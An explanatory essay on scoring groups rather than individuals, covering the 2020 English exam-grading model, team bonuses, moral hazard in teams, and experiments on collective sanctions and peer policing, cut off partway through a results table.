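# Scoring Groups: Responsibility, Incentives and Free-Riding When AI Systems Judge Teams, Neighbourhoods and Communities

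## What does it mean to score a group, and who then answers for the score?

A group score is a number or rating for a whole group, such as a school class, a work team, a neighbourhood, an online forum or a set of AI agents. The score often affects the group's members. A team may lose a bonus, for example, or police may patrol a street more often. A group consequence is a reward, penalty or treatment that falls on every member because of the group score. People scored groups long before AI, and many of the systems now in use are plain statistical formulas or human judgements.

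In England, for example, when the pandemic led to exams being cancelled in 2020, exam boards used a statistical model, with no AI in it, to forecast each school's spread of grades from its past results, and pupils received grades from that spread. Managers whose firms use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can use a dashboard to compare the share of active users in different teams, though the comparison itself is arithmetic rather than AI. Some American police forces have used forecasting software such as PredPol, which divided a city into small squares and marked those where crime seemed most likely that day. On Reddit, a site made up of member-run forums, company staff can "quarantine" a forum, and every member then sees a warning before entering. And when several AI agents, usually language models with tools, write a program together, a developer may run one set of tests on the finished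 program and record a single pass or fail for the whole team.

### Two separate choices

The operator, meaning whoever runs the scoring, chooses whether to measure individuals or the group, and whether the consequences apply to individuals or the group. These choices are independent, though people often treat them as one.

| | Consequence for the individual | Consequence for the group |
|---|---|---|
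| **Individuals measured** | A firm sets each employee a personal quota of AI queries | Platform staff judge single posts, then close the forum to all its members |
| **Group measured** | A school's past results limit the grade that one pupil can get | A team's joint output misses its target and every member loses the bonus |

The personal quota comes from a medical-device company studied in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The company required roughly 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The lost bonus is a standard case in economics. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) summarises a 1982 proposal by the economist Bengt Holmström under which all members are penalised whenever the team misses a target fixed in advance. The school case is less clear-cut than its table cell suggests, because teachers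 also ranked the pupils individually.

Complaints about group scoring often concern only one of the two choices, the measurement or the consequence. A pupil who says last year's class should not affect her grade objects to the measurement, while a worker who did his part and lost his bonus objects to the consequence. Better measurement may not help the worker, because a firm can have complete records on every employee and still cut everybody's bonus.

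Free-riding in a group means contributing less because the other members share the benefit of one's effort but not the burden. A collective sanction is a penalty on a whole group for what one or more members did. Peer policing means members watching, pressuring or punishing one another, which is often what those who impose collective sanctions hope for.

Team members may put pressure on one another even without an outside penalty. In *We Hold Ourselves Accountable*, Stewart, Snyder and Kou (2021) define team accountability as members' "shared expectations of being held answerable for their common actions or decisions", and argue that members reward and sanction one another as those expectations form. They followed 65 teams of Irish business students through a three-month simulation. In established teams, accountability was associated with more effort and more willingness to go on working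 together, but not with significantly better results on the task. An eight-item questionnaire given to students is weak evidence for a claim about firms, but the result is a reason not to assume that a team that feels answerable will also perform well.

### Three ways to build the score

The simplest way to score a group is to average its members' data. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard does this and compares the average with an expected figure. According to *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard* (zachminers, 2025), a post on the company's blog, the expected figure is an average of the results for matching roles across the firm, weighted by the mix of roles in the group. Suppose a team has six salespeople and four engineers, and across the firm 50 per cent of salespeople and 80 per cent of engineers use the assistant. The expected figure for the team is 0.6 × 50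 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 per cent. If seven of the ten use it, the team is eight percentage points above expectation.

A second method measures only a joint result, as with the tests on the agents' program, so the operator has one figure and no data on individual members. In Li and Schnedler's model, the boss sees only whether the team's output met the target, not who contributed or who asked whom for help.

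The remaining method judges a group's present members by the group's past results, as England did with exam grades in 2020. Ofqual (2020), the exam regulator, set out the procedure in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Teachers gave each pupil the grade he or she would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous, and awarding them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. So the exam boards forecast a distribution of grades for each school and subject from the school's earlier results, adjusted it for how well this year's candidates had done in previous exams, and used the teachers' ranking to share out the grades. If the forecast allowed a large class one A*, the pupil ranked first got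 it and the pupil ranked second did not, however good she was. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting the past data, the model put more weight on the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for so few.

Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of final grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. The Independent reported that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40 per cent of predicted A-level grades. Both figures can be right, because a grade lowered by one is still within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) accepts that a school's history is a reasonable guide to how generously its teachers mark, but objects to binding pupils so tightly to that history when grades are supposed to reflect individual achievement.

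An operator who averages members' data can check that data to see who did what, but an operator with only a joint result has no such data to check. Under projection the records exist, though many belong to other people.

### Why operators score groups

Sometimes the individual data are missing, as in 2020, when there were no exam scripts to mark. Sometimes they could be collected, but doing so would cost too much. Li and Schnedler, following the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, note that outsiders do not know what happens inside a team, and a firm that wanted to know would have to pay somebody to watch.

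Individual data can also be intrusive. Microsoft's dashboard shows group figures only for groups of a minimum size. The default is ten employees, and an administrator can lower it to five. Microsoft told customers in a notice that the minimum is meant to protect individual privacy. The protection is partial, because if a team of ten scores 0%, everyone who sees the figure knows that none of the ten uses the assistant.

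The most interesting reason to score a group is that individual figures can mislead about joint work. Li and Schnedler assume a task that yields nothing unless at least two people contribute, and give the example of two members whose efforts, c₁ and c₂, produce an output of 4√(c₁ × c₂). If each puts in 1, the output is 4, and if either puts in nothing, the output is 0. Judged by what would be lost without them, each member produced all 4, so the two contributions add up to twice what the team made, however closely the members are observed.

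People also change their behaviour to suit an individual measure. At the medical-device company, query counts bunched at the required 200, and 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task. After the firm revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100, the number of queries fell by 30 percent, and Gong and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the fall to fewer repeated or off-task queries. The sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 percent. This is evidence against personal quotas, but it does not support averaging, since a team average of padded counts is also padded. It favours group scores only where the operator can measure a joint result that matters in its own right.

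### Four senses of "responsible"

When a group scores badly, asking who is responsible can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, drawing on a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Someone may have *caused* the result, but this is hard to settle in a group. Suppose a team of five succeeds if at least three members do their part, and four do nothing. If any one of the four had worked, the team would still have had only two workers and failed, so none of them made the difference. Porter and colleagues suggest another test, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. Three idle members are enough to make this team fail, but two are not. Each of the four is a necessary part of some such set of three, so each is a cause.

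Some accounts also treat causation as a matter of degree. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* describes a measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A person's score is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of other people who would have to act differently before that person's choice became decisive. In a committee vote of 6–5, each member of the majority scores 1. In a vote of 11–0, each scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch first. In the team of five, each idler's score falls as more people idle, from 1 when three are idle to 1/2 when four are and 1/3 when all five are.

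Someone may have had a *duty* to prevent the result. Porter and colleagues require such a duty to be clear, suited to its context, within the person's power and compatible with their other duties. An employee with no say over her colleagues could hardly have a duty to secure the whole team's score.

Someone may have to *bear the consequences*. Porter and colleagues mean legal liability here, but for group scores the sense must also cover a lost bonus, a lowered grade or a closed forum. Someone may also *deserve blame*, which on their account requires that the person helped to cause the outcome, could reasonably have foreseen it, could have chosen otherwise, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

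Porter and colleagues hold that someone is liable only if they caused the harm and had a legal duty. Group penalties require neither, so a member can be punished without having caused anything, neglected any duty or deserved any blame. Much of the dispute about group scores is over whether that is ever acceptable. Porter and colleagues also hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but that it cannot bear legal duties or liability, because no legal system treats it as a person, and cannot bear moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. If so, when a team of AI agents fails, the duties, liability and blame must fall on people or institutions.

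### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody, and he thought both distort the notion of responsibility. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued against purely collective blame because, if only the organisation is held responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. This objection applies closely to group scores.

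Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, criticises the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. He advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. He concedes that this doesn't account for all of the harm, which can exceed the sum of everyone's faults. For the remainder, he proposes naming people in advance whose job is to oversee the organisation's design and who will answer for it if they neglect that job.

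*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes cases where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible from cases where a group needs to act and its members must divide up the task. Li and Schnedler's model connects the two. Their boss is unwilling to blame anyone who did not cause the failure. When a jointly responsible team fails, she cannot tell who should have stepped forward, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this, so nobody steps forward. Declaring one member responsible solves the problem, but only if the boss cannot blame the others. The result depends on her scruples, since a boss without them could impose Holmström's penalty on everyone.

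Responsibility for producing the score is also spread across many hands. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) trace how different people frame the problem, choose the data, and train and monitor the model, often using components from other companies, so a harm may originate at one stage or several. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the same problem in systems where many AI agents interact to produce a collective action. Cooper and colleagues also describe the temptation to blame the computer. They use a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, who points out that a bullet helps cause a shooting but nobody thinks it intended to.

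The 2020 grades raised nearly all of these issues. The government abandoned the model in favour of the teachers' grades, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", as Inverness Courier's *From ‘mutant algorithms’ to resignations* recounts. The head of Ofqual resigned, and a day later the education department announced that its most senior civil servant was standing down. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, also faced calls to resign. At a hearing published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair reminded Ofqual that the secretary of state had directed it on 31 March to mandate the method of calculating grades. FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco* took its headline, "The blame lies with us collectively", from Ofqual's evidence to the committee, and quoted the opposition's education spokeswoman, Kate Green, who said that Williamson was responsible. The pupils whose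 grades fell were the first to bear the consequences, but they were not responsible for the forecast in any of the other three senses.

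## Why do members of a scored team slack off, and by how much?

Members of a work team can usually affect their joint score, unlike the pupils of 2020, who could not change their schools' past results. Economists have asked whether doing so is worth the effort to them. The standard treatment is Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper on moral hazard in teams. Economists use "moral hazard" to mean the problem that arises when nobody can see how hard a person works, so nobody can pay for effort directly.

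### Splitting the output

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out Holmström's model and fills the gaps in his proof. Each of two or more team members chooses how much effort to make, which is a burden to him and which the others cannot observe. Everyone can see the team's total output, and a sharing rule fixes in advance what each member receives at each level of output. The shares must add up to the whole output. Holmström proved that no such rule can produce an equilibrium in which every member makes the efficient effort. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only his own effort. Efficient effort maximises the value of the output minus the total burden of producing it.

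Suppose five people work together, and a member who makes effort e adds e to the output at a personal cost of e²/2. The marginal benefit of effort to the team is 1 and the marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort is 1. If everyone chooses it, the team produces 5 at a total cost of 2.5, which leaves each member with 0.5. But if the five split the output equally, each receives only a fifth of what he adds, so he stops at an effort of 0.2, where the marginal cost is 1/5. The team then produces 1, and each member is left with 0.18 after the cost of his effort. A member who raised his effort to 1 while the others stayed at 0.2 would lose 0.14, because his share would be 0.36 and his cost 0.5.

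Each of n members chooses an effort of 1/n, so the team produces 1 whether it has five members or fifty. Unequal shares don't raise output here, because each member's effort equals his share and the shares add up to 1, but they can help in other settings. *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) shows that an employer may benefit from rewarding identical members unequally, which creates a leader who overworks and followers who underwork. This is more likely when the team is small, its members are patient and one member's work makes the others more productive.

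No rule that hands out the whole output can keep all five members at an effort of 1. Suppose one member eases off to 0.9. He saves 0.095 in effort, so the rule must cut his pay by at least that much to deter him. Nobody knows which of the five eased off, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by 0.095, or 0.475 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, so total pay can fall by only 0.1. Border shows that this holds in general, even for rules with sudden jumps, such as a bonus at a threshold.

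### Paying nothing for a near miss

Holmström's solution was to let the team lose money. If output reaches 5, each member receives 1, and if it falls short, nobody receives anything. A member who expects the other four to work fully now chooses between working, which earns him 1 at a cost of 0.5, and slacking, which earns him nothing, so he works. This succeeds where sharing fails because everyone loses their payment when one person slacks, so the total penalty can be as large as deterrence requires.

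Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out, however, that full effort is not the only equilibrium. If a member expects the other four to do nothing, he would have to produce all 5 himself, at a cost of 12.5, to earn 1. So he does nothing too, and the team remains idle.

A member who expects a colleague to fall short may also decide to cover for him. In the example, this is worthwhile as long as the effort costs less than 1, which allows an effort of up to about 1.41. One member can therefore do nothing while the other four put in 1.25 each. The team still reaches 5 and everyone receives 1. None of the four can ease off without losing the payment, and the fifth has no reason to start working.

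| Rule and behaviour | Effort of each member | Output | Left to each member after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Group penalty, all work | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Group penalty, one idles | four at 1.25, one at 0 | 5 | 0.22 for the four, 1 for the idler |
| Group penalty, none work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two members idled, the other three would each have to put in 1.67, at a cost of 1.39, and would rather give up. So the penalty limits free-riding in this team but doesn't rule it out. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what the members expect of one another.

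### The outsider who keeps the money

Suppose the team produces 4.9. The contract requires the members to give up all of it, but once they have it, all five would rather tear up the contract and share the output. They can see this coming, so the threat does not deter them. Rasmusen explains that they need to promise the forfeited output to an outsider, who will insist on collecting it. Holmström suggested a manager whose only function is to receive whatever the contract leaves over. Rasmusen finds it interesting that such a manager is really the team's employee and "truly a 'public servant.'"

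He also saw that the outsider has an interest in the team's failure, because he receives 4.9 if it just fails and nothing if it succeeds. An employer can be in the same position. If a firm pays each member 0.6 for reaching 5, it keeps 2 when they succeed and 4.9 when they just miss. Firms that want to hire the same people next year have reasons not to exploit this, and Li and Schnedler assume that a boss must honour her promise when the team succeeds. Still, this is a good reason not to let anyone who profits from a bad group score set the target or do the measuring.

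Rasmusen proposed a contract that needs no outsider, provided that members dislike risk. When output is too low, his "massacre" contract uses a lottery to pick one member, who receives the entire output plus a fine from each of the others. With fines of 1 and an output of 4.9, the winner gets 8.9 and the other four lose 1 each. A member receives 0.98 on average, the same as under an equal split, so the lottery adds no deterrent for someone who cares only about averages. It can deter members who dislike risk, if they dislike it enough or have enough money to lose. Rasmusen proves that if any rule that hands out the whole output can achieve efficient effort in his model, this one can, because no other lottery is as risky. He concedes that random punishment may be "morally distressing", and the slacker is no more likely than anyone else to be fined.

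The members would also want to cancel the lottery as soon as they saw the bad result. Rasmusen's remedy is to apply the punishment immediately and automatically, before anyone can renegotiate. He was writing in 1987 about contracts on paper, but a payroll system that docked pay as soon as a team's score arrived would do the same.

### When the measurement is noisy

The example assumes that output is measured exactly, but real scores contain errors. Suppose the measured figure can be off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. Half the time, a fully diligent team now measures below the target of 5 and its members are paid nothing. The firm can lower the target to 4, which a diligent team always reaches. But then a member who halves his effort cuts the team's chance of passing only from 100 to 75 per cent. He loses 0.25 in expected payment and saves 0.375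 in effort, so he slacks. To get full effort from him, the firm must make failure cost each member 2, for example by adding a fine of 1 to the lost payment of 1.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes this kind of arrangement for a single worker and gives two conditions for it to work. A worker who makes the right effort must be certain to escape punishment, and a result below the target must prove that he did not make that effort. Where errors have no fixed limit, neither condition holds, and any target either punishes some diligent teams or lets some slack ones through. Harsh penalties then expose diligent people to risk, and the firm ultimately has to pay higher wages to workers who dislike that risk.

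Holmström's better-known result, the "informativeness principle", is that an additional measurement is worth using if, and only if, it reveals something more about what the worker did. By this principle, an employer with a usable record of each person's work should not base pay on the team's score alone. However, the principle comes from a model with only one kind of effort, and Holmström now thinks that strong financial incentives inside firms are often harmful.

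### What happened when shops paid team bonuses

In April 2014 a German bakery chain with 1,300 employees introduced a team bonus in 97 of its 193 shops. *Team Incentives and Performance* (2015) reports the trial, which Friebel, Heinz and colleagues designed. They ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly chose one shop from each pair to get the bonus. A shop that met its monthly sales target received €100 to share among the eligible staff in proportion to their hours. Each percentage point above the target added €50, up to a maximum of €300. The average shop had seven workers, of whom about five were eligible, so meeting the target was worth about €20 a month to each of them. Some of the firm's managers had considered a team bonus before and thought that free-riding would make it useless.

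Over three months, sales in the bonus shops rose by about 3 per cent relative to the others. The number of customers rose by nearly as much, while the amount each customer spent hardly changed. Staff most likely served more people by working faster and helping one another more. In interviews, shop assistants said that a queue moves faster when one person takes the money and another hands over the goods, and that a quiet shift can bake bread or make sandwiches for the busy one that follows. Each euro paid in bonuses, including the larger bonuses that supervisors and managers earned from the extra sales, brought in €3.80 of sales and €2.10 of operating profit. The firm then extended the scheme to every shop, and the shops that had gone without it caught up.

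This is strong evidence that a small shared reward can pay for itself. It is weaker evidence about slacking because the experiment compared a team bonus with no bonus, so we don't know how much these teams would have sold without free-riding.

The bonus raised sales by 5.5 per cent in shops in towns of more than 60,000 people and by 3.8 per cent in mid-sized towns, but it had no effect in villages. Friebel and colleagues suggest that village customers are regulars with little choice of shop, so faster service wins few extra sales. If so, free-riding explains little of the village result, because the score there would not have risen much even if the whole team had worked harder.

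About 30 per cent of the staff were "mini-jobbers", part-timers who earned up to €450 a month free of tax. The firm left them out of the bonus because going over the limit would have made their whole income taxable. The bonus also had no effect on sales in the half of the shops where mini-jobbers did the largest share of the work. Fewer people in those shops had a reason to work harder, but Friebel and colleagues note that the effect fell off too steeply for that to be the whole explanation. They infer that the work of mini-jobbers and eligible staff was complementary, meaning that each person's effort was worth more when the others also made an effort. The eligible staff evidently could not persuade their colleagues to make up the difference. In the journal version of the paper, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) conclude that peer pressure did little to overcome free-riding.

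*Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance* (Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues, 2020) reports a less clear result from an experiment in autumn 2013 in the 122 stores of a Dutch chain selling clothes, shoes and sports goods. For six weeks, 72 randomly chosen stores competed in groups of four with similar recent sales growth. In each group, everyone in the store whose sales grew most won a bonus: €75 for full-time staff, €50 for part-timers and €25 for those on call. The contest was designed to reduce noise, because ranking similar stores against one another removes the effects of things that hit all the stores at once, such as holidays, weather and advertising. These accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in weekly sales growth.

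Sales growth was 1.5 percentage points higher in the competing stores, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3 points or more, so this does not prove that the contest failed. Earlier experiments in similar shops found effects of 0 to 5 per cent.

Delfgaauw and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether friendly teams free-ride less. In theory, people who care about their colleagues count part of the colleagues' gain as their own. In the worked example, a member who values a colleague's money at a quarter of his own gains 0.2 for himself from each unit he adds to the output and another 0.2 from what the other four receive, so he chooses an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Before the contest, the researchers asked staff about friendships at work and whether they liked to meet outside it. Stores that scored one standard deviation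 higher on this scale gained about 2 percentage points more from the contest, and the contest's effect was statistically significant only in roughly the most cohesive quarter of stores. The link between cohesion and gains remained after the researchers controlled for leadership style, shared commitment to the team's goals, store size and the mix of staff.

Friendliness was not randomly assigned to stores, however, so something else about the friendly stores may explain their response. Only 35 per cent of employees in the average store answered the first survey. The contest itself did not make teams noticeably more or less friendly. Staff reported helping one another slightly more, and peer pressure did not change.

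Evidence on schoolteachers is more divided. Delfgaauw and colleagues' review includes a 2002 study by Lavy, which found that pupils did better when teachers earned bonuses as a team, and three later studies with mixed results. A school is usually a much larger team than a bakery shop, and in the worked example a teacher who shared a reward equally with 49 colleagues would put in a fiftieth of the efficient effort. That may explain some weak results, though test scores also depend on much that teachers don't control.

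### Naming one person

Holmström's penalty works only if someone is willing to impose it, and the scrupulous boss in Li and Schnedler's model is unwilling to. They work out, step by step, how sure of guilt she would have to be.

In this model, members get a chance, one after another in random order, to take charge, which means doing their own part and asking the others for help. If one member passes, the chance goes to the next. Only the last member to pass causes the failure, because until then someone else might still have stepped in. In a team of five, the boss can assign any particular member at most a one-in-five probability of having caused the failure.

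Suppose each bonus is 1, and punishing an innocent person feels to her as bad as losing 3. Withholding a bonus then saves her 1 but brings an expected loss that feels like 3 times the probability that the person is innocent, so she withholds it only if she is more than two-thirds sure of guilt. A one-in-five chance of guilt is far too low, so everybody keeps the bonus and nobody takes charge.

Now the boss declares one member responsible, and the organisation's rules guarantee the others their bonuses whatever happens. The others have no reason to take charge, but Li and Schnedler assume they will still help a colleague who asks, because refusing someone who is already working is unpleasant. The named member is therefore the only person who can be expected to start the work. If the team misses the target, the boss knows whom to blame and can withhold that member's bonus with a clear conscience.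 The named member knows this too, so she starts the work and the team succeeds.

Without the guarantee, any member might lose a bonus and so might have been the one to take charge, and the boss again has to guess who was responsible. Protecting four people from punishment makes the team work harder, even though this boss never wanted to punish them, because she then knows who could have been expected to act. She needs to know that before she can blame anyone.

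Li and Schnedler offer a proof but no data, and their result depends on several conditions. Naming a leader achieves nothing if nobody on the team can get the others to help, and it is unnecessary if exactly one member can, because that person is responsible anyway. If output depends partly on luck, the boss must be prepared to sometimes blame the named person for bad luck. The model also assumes that colleagues always help when the right person asks. If they can quietly refuse, the named person may end up answering for something outside her power, and on Porter and colleagues' account she could not have had a duty to prevent it.

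An employer might have software apply the penalty, which would remove the manager's scruples as an obstacle but not every reason to hesitate. Li and Schnedler also mention that staff who feel unfairly treated may retaliate, appeal or threaten legal action, and they could do so whether a manager or a formula cut their pay.

### When a group reward beats an individual one

The worked example is unfavourable to teams because it assumes that efforts simply add up. In that case, a firm that can measure each person's work loses nothing by paying people separately. Orange picking comes close to this. Delfgaauw and colleagues cite an early field experiment in which Erev and colleagues found substantial free-riding among pickers when team pay replaced individual pay.

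Individual effort need not shrink as a team grows if the work is complementary, meaning that each person's effort makes the others' more productive. Suppose a team's output is the square of the sum of the square roots of its members' efforts. If five members each put in 1, the output is 25, and a little more effort from any of them adds output at a rate of 5 per unit of effort. With an equal share, that member receives a fifth of the 5, which is 1, just enough to make an effort of 1 worthwhile. In a team of ten, extra effort adds 10 per unit and a member receives a tenth of it, so he again chooses 1. Members still free-ride, since the efficient effort in the team of five would be 5. Friebel and colleagues use a formula from the same family in their model, and when complementarity is weaker than in this example, individual effort does fall with team size.

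This may be why the larger bakery shops, if anything, responded more strongly to the bonus than the smaller ones. But even the larger shops had small teams. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that when an employer sees only joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, and report that American survey data on workers fit this. One idle person cuts output by a fifth in a team of five, which the employer will probably notice, but by only 2 per cent in a team of fifty, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

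Individual pay also tends to discourage workers from helping each other. Even if the bakery had measured individual sales, an assistant on a personal bonus would have had little reason to make sandwiches for the next shift. Holmström similarly warns in his lecture that ranking people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. Hamilton and colleagues found that output rose when a garment factory moved from individual to team production, and that some workers joined teams although their earnings fell. The factory changed the organisation of the work and the pay together, so the gain may not be due to the pay.

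The same review describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that changed only the reward, paying students to visit the gym and the library more often. Team rewards worked better than individual ones when students knew their teammates, but worse when they did not know who their teammate was.

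## Does punishing everyone make members police one another?

In a study by Babcock and colleagues, students responded better to a team reward when they knew their teammates, possibly because people who know one another can remind, embarrass and report one another. Defenders of collective sanctions count on this. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson made the argument in his 2003 law review article *Collective Sanctions*. In *Strike one hundred to educate one*, Chapkovski (2021) quotes Levinson's central claim that an authority might punish members it does not hold responsible because they are well placed to "identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals".

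The idea is easiest to see in a group of two, such as an employer and an employee. According to Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, Levinson suggests treating an employer's liability for an employee's wrongs as a collective sanction. An employer whose driver hits a cyclist may have done nothing wrong. But she chose the driver, can check how he drives and can dismiss him, and having to pay for his accidents gives her a reason to use those powers.

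Levinson accepts that collective sanctions may fall on members who deserve no blame, whereas others defend such sanctions by arguing that members who stood by were negligent and deserve some punishment. But his argument requires that members know something about what their colleagues do and have some power over it. A worker with neither the knowledge nor the power cannot police her colleagues, so a firm that docks her pay for their conduct needs a different justification.

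### How the threat might work, and how it might backfire

Chapkovski, following Nakao and Chai, distinguishes three routes by which a collective sanction might reduce offending. Levinson stresses one of these, peer policing. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, give the example of the Grameen Bank, which lends to poor villagers. The bank cannot tell who is a good risk, so villagers form small groups in which each member guarantees the others' loans. People who would have to repay a neighbour's debt have reason to choose their partners carefully and monitor them.

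Group punishment may also deter people without any policing, because someone willing to risk his own bonus may hesitate to cost four colleagues theirs. This depends on his caring about them, so it should work best in friendly teams, which responded most to Delfgaauw and colleagues' sales contest.

Punishing a whole group can also draw out information, since members often know who did it when the authority does not. Miceli recounts that Old English law obliged villagers to raise a hue and cry after a robber, and if they failed to identify him, they had to compensate the victim together. Miceli also illustrates the legal scholar Saul Levmore's idea for getting a culprit to confess. In the example, somebody in an operating theatre causes $500 of harm and the staff will not say who. If a court threatens to collect $600 from each of them, the culprit saves $100 by confessing and paying the $500.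 But if nobody confesses, each innocent person has to pay more than the whole harm, and a culprit who doubts that any court would enforce that has no reason to confess.

Policing takes effort from whoever does it but benefits the whole group, so members can free-ride on one another's policing. Suppose a colleague's carelessness will cost each of five members £10, and confronting him would cause whoever does it bad feeling equivalent to losing £15. Confronting him would save the team £50, but no member would gain by doing it. Even if the bad feeling were equivalent to losing only £5, each member would prefer to leave it to somebody else. Social scientists call this second-order free-riding.

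A collective fine can also remove innocent members' reason to comply, because once a colleague has broken the rule, a member will be fined whatever she does. If each of her colleagues independently has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it, at least one of them will do so 19 per cent of the time in a team of three and 86 per cent of the time in a team of twenty. In the larger team, her own good conduct hardly affects whether she is fined. She may also resent the fine, and Chapkovski cites earlier experiments in which people who cooperated and were punished anyway cooperated less afterwards.

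Finally, members may hide offences together. Suppose a firm will dock everyone £100 if an inspector finds that anyone has broken a safety rule. The threat of losing £100 gives each member a reason to prevent an offence, but also a reason to hide it from the inspector once it has happened. If the rule is tedious enough and inspections are rare, the team does best by breaking it together and pressing anyone inclined to talk to keep quiet. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn built a formal theory of such groups in 1990, in which members can press one another to obey the authority or to resist it.

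Miceli concludes that collective sanctions can fail to expose offenders in both large and small groups. In a large group an offender can stay anonymous, and nobody tries hard to find him. In a small one everybody may know who he is and refuse to give him up. Miceli therefore expects collective sanctions to extract information best from groups of moderate size that do not last long enough to become loyal. He reports a similar problem with companies, which may police their staff less when liable for staff crimes, for fear of uncovering some. These arguments are theoretical, and Miceli offers no data on how often either problem occurs.

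### Fining three people for one

Chapkovski's own experiment tested whether members would police one another. He put 108 Columbia University students into groups of three that stayed together for 15 rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid half a token to each of the three members, 1.5 in total, but a selfish student would contribute nothing because they got back only half of each token they gave.

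The computer had a one-in-three chance of inspecting each group in each round. Under individual sanctions, any student it caught contributing 10 tokens or fewer lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, all three students in the group lost 7 if it caught any of them doing so. In some groups the students could then punish one another, paying 1 token to take 2 from a groupmate, up to a limit. The researcher kept identities hidden so that nobody could carry a grudge from one round to the next.

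| Average contribution, out of 20 | Only the offender loses 7 | All three lose 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Students cannot punish one another | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Students can punish one another | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Peer punishment raised contributions, but collective fines did not. Levinson's argument implies that the bottom right-hand cell should have the highest figure, because those students had both a reason to police one another and the means to do it, but they contributed less than students who faced individual fines. Chapkovski reports that gap as statistically significant, but his test appears to count every student's choice in every round separately, although there were only 36 groups. His basic regression, which allows for repeated choices by the same person, shows no significant difference between the two kinds of fine. It is safer to conclude that collective fines brought no benefit and that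 the evidence of harm is weak.

The fine was also small. Raising a contribution from nothing to the safe level of 11 cost a student 5.5 tokens, while a one-in-three chance of losing 7 meant an average loss of about 2.3. A selfish student would have ignored the fine under either regime. The experiment shows that making a weak fine collective did not strengthen it, either through concern for the others or through pressure from them. Chapkovski had predicted that students would punish one another more under collective fines, but the results he reports concern contributions, so they do not settle whether students did.

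Chapkovski attributes the failure to a sense of unfairness. In a survey after the game, most students judged collective sanctions unfair, and those who thought their regime fairer had contributed more. But students may have called the rule unfair because they had just been fined for someone else's choices. When peer punishment was available, men contributed more under collective fines than under individual ones (14.7 tokens against 10.0), while women contributed less (8.1 against 12.0). Chapkovski had not set out to study gender, and each cell had few students, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

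A harsher penalty worked better in an earlier experiment by Fatas and colleagues, which Chapkovski describes. When a group's average contribution fell short, one randomly chosen member lost their share of the project. Participants thought this unfair but cooperated more. The chance of this penalty rose with the number of offenders, whereas in Chapkovski's groups a second offender did not increase the fine.

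### Groups that bind themselves

Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, studied groups whose members could not tell who was at fault. Groups of four played 50 rounds. Each member held 20 tokens and contributed either all or none of them, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to each of the four members. Everyone saw the exact total contributed. Each member also received a signal about what each of the others had done, but it was wrong 40 per cent of the time.

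Some groups could punish particular members, and others could only punish everyone. In each case, some groups decided after seeing the results and others committed beforehand. In the groups that could commit to punishing everyone, members voted before each round on a rule that would take 20 tokens from each of the four if anyone failed to contribute. The computer carried out the vote of one member drawn at random.

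This is Holmström's group penalty, except that the members impose it on themselves. Contributing costs a member 10 tokens net. If the other three contribute, a member who holds back loses 20 tokens, so contributing is better. If any of the others holds back, the member loses the 20 tokens anyway, and contributing adds another 10 to the loss. Everyone contributing and nobody contributing are therefore both equilibria.

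| Share who contributed in the last ten rounds | Group decides afterwards | Group commits beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing particular members | 28.7% | 49.7% |
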